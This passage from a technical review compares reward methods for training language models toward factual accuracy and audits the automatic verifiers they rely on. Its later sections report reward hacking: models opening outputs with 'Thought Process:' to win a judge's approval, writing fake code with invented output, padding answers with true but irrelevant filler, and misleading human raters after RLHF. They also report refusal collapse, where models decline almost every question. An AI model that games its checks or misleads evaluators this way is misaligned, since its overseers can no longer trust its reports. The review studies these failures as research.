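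Under smoothed precision, the threshold for adding a claim depends on the response's current score. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported changes the expected score from $S/(T+1)$ to $(S+p)/(T+2)$, which is an improvement only if $p$ is greater than $S/(T+1)$. A further claim must be 80% likely to be supported in the second biography, but only 67% likely in the third. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when a response makes no claims. It also rewards detail slightly, because one correct claim out of one scores 0.5 and fifty out of fifty score 0.98, whereas plain precision gives both a perfect score.

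Under the all-or-nothing reward, one error lowers the reward as much as ten do. Adding a claim can never raise the expected reward, so the safest biography makes no checkable claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a biography with 4 claims has a 66% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 claims has a 12% chance.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined three terms:

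$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu R$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight on detail, not an error penalty. $R$ is 1 if the starting model judges the response better than one of its own, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. In the first biography above, a detail weight of 0.1 lowers the threshold for adding a claim from 73% to 65%.

The researchers added the other terms because models rewarded only for precision had learned to give much shorter, less detailed answers, since a single correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty with no errors. They also had to speed up VeriScore, and running its steps in parallel cut the scoring time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds.

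They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of ten responses to each of 3,000 questions. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they trained one model with DPO, on pairs of responses that differed in precision but had similar lengths, and several others with GRPO without group normalisation. The table gives averages over six test sets. Win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's.

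| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the best responses | 55.9% | 17.5 | n/a | 51.0 |
| Then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | n/a | 37.8 |
| Then GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
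| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In the main result, the error rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The model was trained for precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero, so no term directly rewarded the extra detail.

Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in this experiment either. It raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 but lowered the win rate. The smoothing may have helped keep the answers long, since it rewards adding more claims when a model has many safe ones. Adding the detail term raised precision and detail further, but the win rate fell to 36.9, partly because the model included true statements with little relevance to the question.

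The model trained with all three terms and the larger detail weight made 15 more supported claims than the headline model and 6 more unsupported ones, or 2.5 more supported claims for each additional unsupported one. It is the better model for anyone who accepts that ratio, although GPT-4o preferred the headline model's answers.

Claim counts also don't show whether claims have become less specific. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model said only that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. This is safer, but a vague claim receives the same reward as a precise one.

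Two comparisons in the table bear on whether training against wrong samples helps. DPO, which trains against less precise responses, scored 12 points higher on precision than fine-tuning on the best responses and produced 8 more supported claims. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training and the new questions. GRPO with the precision reward beat DPO by only 2 points of precision and 4 supported claims, so sampling fresh responses during training seems to have mattered less. None of the models trained on a reward that counts correct claims and ignores errors, so the experiment can't show how well that would work.

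### One contradiction loses everything

Chen, Asai and colleagues' method, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), uses an all-or-nothing reward that gives abstentions a full point. For each training prompt, they stored up to ten relevant web pages. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against the eight most relevant passages. The response scores 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so it can score 1 even if it makes claims that the passages don't address.

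They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on real user requests. The table gives the 8B model's results. The first two columns show the percentage of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about subjects that are often obscure (the WildHallucinations test). The short-question column shows the percentage of wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's general answers.

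| Training | Biographies | Obscure subjects | Average | Short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best responses | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality reward | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

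The average error rate on long answers fell by 1.0 point with fine-tuning, 8.5 with DPO, 21.3 with the VeriScore reward and 24.4 with the binary reward. The binary reward's advantage over VeriScore was small, but it barely lowered the model's AlpacaEval score, whereas VeriScore lowered it by 12.5 points. The advantage was larger with the 4B model, whose error rate on long answers was 37.7% with the binary reward and 46.9% with VeriScore.

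On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims and lost 0.2 correct ones. If it had cut correct and unsupported claims in the same proportion, it would have lost nearly 5 correct ones. None of the short-answer results in the previous section comes close to this ratio of errors removed to correct answers lost.

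The same training also changed how the model answered short questions when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". The table gives percentages, some of them calculated from the reported error rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
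| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

The model lost about 0.05 right answers for each error avoided on PopQA and 0.21 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but these figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. As with the short-answer penalties, training changed which answers the model gave but left the number it knew almost unchanged. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA, against 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, against 48.2%.

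These results are surprising, because a correct answer earns no more reward than not answering, and only the KL anchor keeps the model giving correct answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that the method lowers the probability of responses with errors and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. The formula for the best possible model in the first section gives the same result, because every error-free response has the same reward and training therefore multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

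The guarantee doesn't prevent answers from getting shorter, because short answers are more often free of errors. Suppose a model writes a 4-claim biography half the time and a 20-claim one half the time, and each claim has a 90% chance of being right. If training removed every response with an error and left the proportions of the rest unchanged, only 16% of the remaining biographies would be long.

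Chen, Asai and colleagues found a worse version of this in practice. With an anchor strength of 0.001, a model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, which rarely contradicted anything. Raising the strength to 0.003 prevented this. However, the paper lists 0.001 as the setting for its successful 8B model, so the safe value isn't clear. This comparison may have used the 4B model, whose listed setting is 0.003. The researchers stopped training whenever a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which probably helped preserve the model's other skills.

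They tested other rewards to find out why the binary one worked. Converting VeriScore to a pass-or-fail score with a 50% precision threshold still made general answers worse, so a binary score isn't enough by itself. Having the verifier rate responses from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model learned to write in a style that the verifier rated highly. They conclude that the reward needs to be binary and based on the whole response.

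The large gap between fine-tuning and GRPO doesn't measure the value of penalising errors, because fine-tuning used one fixed set of responses from the original model, while GRPO kept sampling from the current model and trained on far more text. DPO used the same scores as the VeriScore run and also trained against bad responses, yet it achieved less than half that run's reduction. Online training, or something else that differs between DPO and GRPO, must therefore account for much of the gap. DPO, which added the worse responses, did 7.5 points better than fine-tuning, but it also made four passes through its data while fine-tuning made only one. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning on fresh, error-free responses would have been a fairer comparison with GRPO.

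### Separate rewards for recall and truthfulness

Li and colleagues came closer to testing whether counting errors adds anything to counting correct claims. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, checked the claims in them against Wikipedia, and kept the important supported ones as a checklist of about 11 items. The checklist therefore contains only facts the model can already produce.

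Their reward has three main parts, whose weights sum to one:

- Recall is the share of checklist items that the response states correctly.
- Checklist accuracy is the number of items stated correctly, divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted.
- Truthfulness is the average score of all the claims in the response, from a model trained to tell the starting model's supported claims from its refuted ones.

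They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights and tested it on LongWiki, which asks about Wikipedia topics, and LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of specific subjects. The table gives percentages. Recall is measured against a fixed target of 32 supported claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, not against the checklist, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

| Weights: recall / checklist accuracy / truthfulness | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
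|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | n/a |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 49.0 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9 | 43.4 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |

Without the truthfulness term, the model gave many more correct claims on LongFact, but its precision fell slightly on both tests. Compared with that model, giving truthfulness half the weight raised LongWiki precision by 13 points without reducing recall, and improved both measures on LongFact.

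Rewarding truthfulness alone had much larger drawbacks. On LongWiki it raised precision to 72% but nearly halved recall, and on LongFact the judge preferred the untrained model's answers. Like plain precision, an average score does not penalise omissions, a weakness that the recall term corrects.

None of the reported runs rewarded recall alone. The run without the truthfulness term still gave two-thirds of its weight to checklist accuracy, which deducts for contradicting known facts. This deduction had little to correct, since checklist accuracy in the run with the best weights started at 0.88 and rose to 0.98. Claims outside the checklist were the bigger problem. A LongFact answer can easily contain 60 claims, so 11 checklist items leave most of them unscored. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for checking every claim in a response than for deducting for errors on facts that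 a reward already covers.

A second comparison in the same paper started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding FActScore precision alone raised LongWiki precision from 53% to 65% and lowered recall from 50% to 47%. When the reward also included the number of claims, precision reached only 57%, but recall rose to 62%. On LongFact, the added term raised recall from 41% to 65% and lowered precision by about 2 points. These figures agree with the ablation in showing that rewards for amount and accuracy offset each other's weaknesses and are not interchangeable.

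### Judging each sentence separately

All these rewards give one score to the whole response, so true sentences share the penalty for a false one. Li and Ng (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, 2025) tried to fix this by scoring each sentence in a model's reasoning separately. A verifier compares each sentence with evidence supplied for the question and gives it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Connecting phrases such as "Wait" normally get 0. Li and Ng add the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

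The method, FSPO, then adjusts the advantage of each sentence. If a response has a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, that sentence's advantage becomes negative. If the response has a negative advantage, its supported sentences get a positive advantage. In a biography with nine true sentences and one false one, the update could encourage the true sentences and discourage the false one. The size of each sentence's advantage still comes from the whole response, so a false sentence in a response of average quality receives almost no penalty.

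Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38% to 58%. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the factually correct answer from two options, rose from 48% to 83%. FSPO also did better than GRPO with the same combined reward but no sentence-level adjustments, which suggests that assigning credit more precisely helps.

These tests use short answers or choices between answers, so the benefit for biographies is still a guess. Li and Ng never trained with only the +1 or only the −1, so their results can't show whether penalising false sentences adds anything to rewarding true ones. Penalising every contradicted sentence could also discourage a model from proposing an idea and then rejecting it, a risk that Atmakuru and Goyal raised.

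### Labelling errors without penalising them

A model can also learn from its errors without any update that makes them less likely. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) took a reasoning model's own responses and used VeriScore to measure the share of supported claims in each reasoning step. They labelled steps above a chosen threshold reliable and those below it unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding new information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised precision from 68% to 80%.

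Fine-tuning on 5,000 such examples teaches the model to write its reasoning, label each step, and base its answer on the reliable steps. The false steps stay in the training text, labelled as unreliable. The threshold for calling a step reliable works like an answer threshold, so the penalty for an error is now set when the data is prepared.

Luo and colleagues compared this with the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards, which they ran themselves. The scores below combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100 and are averaged over five test sets.

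| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers, no labels | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Fine-tuning on labels, original answers | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 71.8 | 73.1 |

Fine-tuning on labels and rewritten answers together beat both kinds of reinforcement learning on both models. However, neither reward helped Qwen3-8B much in these runs, contrary to what Chen, Asai and colleagues reported. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers alone did about as well as reinforcement learning. This is a strong result for positive-only training, and better than results from fine-tuning on the most precise of several responses would suggest. Choosing the best response leaves its errors in the training data, whereas rewriting removes many of them.

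The labels added another 3 to 4 points, so information about which steps were wrong helped even without a negative signal. The model also seems to use the labels when it writes. Its final answers became longer when Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the reverse.

The combined score does not fully reflect the loss of detail. Final answers from the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall stops counting supported claims once a response reaches the typical number for its test set, so a model can drop correct details beyond that number without losing points. GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-5's own criteria for a supported claim.

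## Whether verdicts of falsehood and the reported gains can be trusted

Penalising errors requires a verifier that can recognise them, and automatic verifiers may be much better at recognising true claims. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, the program that scored the long answers in several of the experiments above. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels matched, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

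### Ten rejected claims

A reward that deducts a point for each claim VeriScore rejects would train the model to stop making some claims that are probably true. Based on the audit's figures, the evidence VeriScore retrieves supports three or four of every ten claims it rejects.

The full number of true claims rejected is probably higher than three or four. VeriScore checks each claim against ten search results and gives the same label to claims the results contradict and claims they don't mention. If the chemist's real birthday, 12 March, appears only in a printed obituary, the search won't find it, and "12 March" gets the same verdict as "3 July". The annotators judged each claim only by the evidence they were shown, so they would have confirmed that rejection, and the three or four don't include such claims.

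The number of claims judged unsupported depends on which sources the verifier searches. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies using only each subject's Wikipedia article. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 27.6 claims per biography, and web search supported 12 of them. The Wikipedia article supported only about 5 of those 12, so the recheck labelled the other 7 "unsupported". On these figures, about a third of the claims that a Wikipedia check rejects have support elsewhere on the web.

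The audit's percentages imply that the annotators agreed on only about 80 rejected claims, so with sampling error alone, the share wrongly rejected could be anywhere from about 25% to 45%. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both labelled for web support, and both percentages exclude the rest, which were presumably harder. They also balanced the sample between relevant and irrelevant claims, so the rates may differ in ordinary output. The asymmetry isn't universal either, since the annotators confirmed 76% of acceptances and 78% of rejections when Wikipedia supplied the evidence.

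Similar mistakes occur when a program only has to compare an answer with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of unreliable verifiers. In one of those studies, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. They had been rejected mostly because they used a different language, format or notation from the reference.

### How wrong rejections raise the threshold

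Wrong rejections also make a model more cautious than the designer intended. If the audit's percentages held for the untrained Llama's biographies, the evidence would support 11.6 of their 12 accepted claims and 5.5 of their 15.6 rejected ones. VeriScore would then be accepting 68% of the claims that the evidence supports and 3% of those it doesn't.

If each accepted claim earns 1 point and each rejected claim loses $\lambda$, a claim is worth adding only if its chance of being accepted exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The table converts this threshold into the chance that the claim really has support.

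| Deduction λ | Threshold with a perfect verifier | Threshold with these mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 72% |
| 2 | 67% | 98% |
| 3 | 75% | no claim is worth adding |

If an accepted claim earns one point and a rejected claim loses three, even a claim that certainly has support loses 0.28 points on average, because VeriScore rejects such claims 32% of the time. A biography therefore scores highest on average when it makes no claims.

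Awarding two points for each supported claim and deducting one for every claim has the same flaw as the one-point deduction for errors, since a wrongly rejected claim still loses a point. Rewards that count only supported claims avoid this, because a wrongly rejected claim earns nothing, but they also give the model no reason to leave out a false claim.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes fall evenly on all claims. A search probably misses obscure facts more often than famous ones. If so, the penalty would most reduce what the model says about obscure subjects like the little-known chemist.

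### Better grounds for an accusation

One response is to penalise only the claims that the evidence contradicts, as Binary RAR does. This requires a verifier that can distinguish refuted claims from unsettled ones. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a verifier to label claims "support", "refute" or "not enough information". The verifier earns the full reward for a correct "support" or "refute" label only if it has also found all the relevant evidence, which discourages lucky guesses.

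Most invented details have no published source that contradicts them. If a model makes up a hobby for a chemist, a search will find nothing against it. A model could therefore learn to replace checkable errors with uncheckable ones. Biographies written after Binary RAR training also contained far fewer unsupported claims, which is some reassurance, but that result could depend on the subjects and the verifier.

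Another response is to train the verifier specifically to find errors. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a sentence matching the retrieved documents and being true. In its example, a document gives 1949 as the publication date of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and an answer wrongly gives it as the year Orwell wrote the book. A verifier that only looks for similar wording would probably accept the answer.

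Ma and colleagues collected about 93,000 sentences from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine. One annotator marked whether the documents supported each sentence. A second annotator then decided whether the sentence was true, using other sources where necessary, and wrote down why. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model to follow the same steps.

Only 13% of the sentences were incorrect, so a verifier could look accurate by approving everything. Ma and colleagues therefore measured F1 on the incorrect sentences, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged sentences that were incorrect. Training on sentence-level verdicts alone gave an F1 of 0.32. The added steps raised it to 0.34, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.345.

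The ablation shows that a verifier can easily learn to overlook errors. After supervised training, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts made the verifier worse at both finding incorrect sentences and picking out the worst answer to a question. Adding a reward for judging the documents correctly helped it only with picking out the worst answer. The verifier improved on both measures only when it received an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one.

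An F1 of 0.34 is still weak. A verifier would score about that if it caught a third of the errors and a third of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong, so it would penalise two correct sentences for every incorrect one. When Ma and colleagues used the verifier alone as a reward for Qwen2.5-32B, the number of completely correct answers to 100 test questions rose from 66 to 84, but the average share of correct sentences fell from 91% to 89%. When they added a second model that judged usefulness, 86 answers were completely correct and the average share of correct sentences was 95%. On 94 harder queries, the verifier alone changed almost nothing, while the combination raised the number of completely correct answers from 48 to 59.

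### False accusations and missed errors

A verifier can make a false accusation, by rejecting a correct output, or miss an error, by accepting a wrong one. A developer can often reduce one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other, so it matters which does more harm in training.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied how verifier errors affect GRPO when accepted outputs receive a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0. Suppose a verifier rejects 70% of correct outputs and all wrong ones. Correct outputs then receive 0.3 on average and wrong ones 0. If it instead accepts all correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, the averages are 1 and 0.7. The gap is 0.3 in both cases, and the theory predicts that the model improves as long as the gap is positive, but more slowly when it is small.

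Researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly corrupting the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| False accusations | Missed errors | Gap | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
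| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At a gap of 0.3, missed errors did more harm than false accusations. Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning may explain this, because group normalisation divides the gap by the spread of the rewards. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the spread is about 0.19 with only false accusations, because nearly every reward is 0, and about 0.44 with only missed errors. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast from the verifier that makes only false accusations. The formula predicts the reverse for problems that the model usually solves. Questions about obscure facts are mostly hard for the model, so by this argument missed errors should do more harm there too.

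*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) got mixed results when it swapped the rates of false accusations and missed errors in a set of single runs. With false accusations at 50% and missed errors at 5%, the best test reward was 0.896, compared with 0.878 when the rates were swapped. When the lower rate was 15%, the best reward was 0.860 with false accusations at 50% and 0.886 with missed errors at 50%. The paper concludes that such comparisons don't establish a general preference for either type of error, partly because swapping the rates also changes the verifier's overall accuracy unless half the outputs are correct.

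Random verifier errors are also less of a problem than systematic ones, because a model can't learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a verifier err systematically on arithmetic problems. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models abandoned the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", one model still did most of the arithmetic but stopped improving at 64% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi's figures. With "python", it learned to write imitation code and invent the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes.

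Language models used as judges can also make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit. In their review, Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened that way. They conclude that a judge's mistake does the most harm when the trained model can find and reproduce it, however rare it was at first. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

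In the experiments by Rad and Egashira, the models also got no reward for abstaining. A model whose correct answer was marked wrong could only try another answer, so these mistakes mostly slowed training. A model trained for factual accuracy can instead leave a claim out or say "I don't know", and as the thresholds for biographies show, marking correct claims wrong can then make abstaining the best policy permanently. Missed errors may be more harmful than false verdicts of error in coding, but that doesn't establish that the same is true for factual claims.

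### Human judges

Human evaluators make mistakes that a model can exploit. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can teach a model to persuade evaluators that its wrong answers are right, so that it is rewarded for them as if they were correct.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects when it compared a model before and after training on feedback. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace test set, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, true but misleading statements and unverified claims. Rewarding satisfaction can therefore increase the kinds of claims that a factual reward should discourage.

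An AI assistant helps raters only when it is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually accurate. Those shown a wrong verdict from the assistant did worse than raters with no help, and those shown a correct verdict didn't always accept it. Showing raters only search results avoided the harm but didn't improve their accuracy. A person who reviews sentences that an automatic verifier has marked false may therefore agree with many of the wrong verdicts.

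### Five methods on one model

Even if the verdicts used in training are good enough, any gain in the trained model's accuracy still has to be measured, usually with the same kind of verifier. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods and ran the same tests on the resulting models. FLAME fine-tunes the model partly on its own answers before DPO, FactAlign applies KTO to single sentences as well as whole responses, and KnowRL uses GRPO. FactGRPO is the study's name for the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes the estimate into the prompt, and trains with PPO on rewards from +2 to −2.

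The table gives percentages, except for the number of supported claims. Alpaca-Fact is a set of 253 requests for factual information.

| Training | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: precision | Supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 12.0 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 10.6 | 62.1 |
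| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 11.7 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 11.3 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 10.1 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 0.4 | 10.1 |

No method substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH had high precision on biographies because its answers were only a few words long. The only other significant gain was a tiny one from FactGRPO. After a filter removed irrelevant claims, its combined score for precision and recall on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims required for full recall from 20 to 23.

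FactGRPO and FAITH also made short answers much worse. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO gained fewer than 2 right answers and added 38 errors. FAITH never abstained, although its reward gives credit for appropriate refusals. It also almost never refused in its original set-up, even when the prompt marked the answer as unknown.

Amatya and colleagues also tried to repeat each method's own experiment, and they reproduced some of the gains. The released FactAlign model made 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per response, improving on the 30.5 and 14.7 of the model it started from. When they retrained FactAlign themselves, the resulting model was worse, but they had left out general training data that the original method used.

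FLAME scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, about half the published gain. Training against less accurate responses didn't produce this gain, because FLAME's DPO stage lowered the score slightly, from 54.6 to 54.2. The published scores also fell at that stage, from 49.5 to 47.9. Ordinary DPO lowered the score more, so part of FLAME's advantage came from a smaller loss at this stage, and the rest came from fine-tuning on a suitable set of answers.

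### KnowRL's refusals

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's score can rise even as it gives fewer right answers. The reward is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, plus two other terms. These are +1 for the right format or −1 for the wrong one, and the share of facts in the model's reasoning that an outside source supports. The table shows how each part of the reward affected a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained with it and tested on 300 SimpleQA questions.

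| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer (+2 / +1 / −1) | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but −1 for refusing | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

KnowRL training with the full reward replaced about 60 errors with refusals, which is useful, but the model got five questions right both before and after training. Rewarding supported facts without scoring the answer didn't reduce errors. Errors fell only when a refusal scored better than an error, and they returned when both scored −1. This agrees with the other results on short answers, though 300 questions are too few for differences of a few points to mean much.

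Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions and reproduced its reported gain. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because it attempted far fewer. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

Their own training runs were unstable, and in four of the five the model refused 97% to 100% of the questions by the end. Two of those four used the settings in the released code, whose learning rate is ten times the one in the paper. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped its initial supervised training. The answer reward favours refusing whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds, the condition under which the theory of refusal collapse predicts collapse.

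The fifth run followed the paper on both points and didn't collapse, but its model refused only 0.2% of questions during training. The supervised stage may have removed most of the abstentions that the reward was supposed to reinforce, since an early version of that stage cut refusals from 23% to 4%. The same reward produced models that refused almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the learning rate and the starting point.

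### True claims about something else

A verifier can judge every claim correctly and still reward a bad answer. Amatya and colleagues use "filler claims" for true statements that don't address the request. They asked an early version of FactGRPO for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about Suarez, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The evidence supported nearly all of this, so the reward's factual term was 0.93 out of 1. The relevance term was zero, but it can add at most 0.1 to the total, too little to change the outcome.

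General statements about garden designers are easy to produce for any name, which is the kind of loophole Egashira and colleagues warn about. Padding an answer with them also makes penalties less effective, because it adds no errors to deduct for. A penalty on every unsupported claim would even encourage padding, since general knowledge is safer than details about an obscure person.

It is less clear that training made the problem worse. Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The reward does rise with the number of filler claims, but in this short training run FactGRPO doesn't seem to have exploited this more than the other methods did.

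Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These figures are upper limits because the language model that filtered the claims was often wrong. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the claims it had marked as irrelevant.

### Changing the evidence or the judge

The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of training method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that produced long ones, and it changed the methods' ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO scored just below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A developer could therefore report a gain or no gain for the same biographies, depending on which source was used to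 check them.

The choice of judge also affects results on short answers. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge, up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA changed, and the untrained model's accuracy rose from 42% to 47%, a larger increase than any method achieved. The large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH appeared with both judges, so large differences are more trustworthy than small ones.

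Even when the same program, VeriScore, processed the same responses twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. The rule for scoring responses with no claims can matter even more. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 10% if those responses count as zero and 78% if they are excluded.

The replication is a reason for caution about published gains, but it is weak evidence against the methods themselves. It used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained small adapters instead of all the model's parameters. Each method was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Some training budgets were much smaller than the originals. FactGRPO, for example, had 400 steps out of about 3,700. For the four methods that begin with supervised training, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points, and training with so little effect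 can't show whether a penalty would work at full strength.

Amatya and colleagues didn't test TruthRL or Binary RAR, but Ren and colleagues ran TruthRL as a comparison for KnowRL. With TruthRL, the 7-billion-parameter model above made fewer errors on the 300 SimpleQA questions (61%, down from 78%) and refused more often (38%, up from 20%), while the number of right answers fell from five to four. This supports the claim that TruthRL reduces errors, though the model had few right answers to lose.
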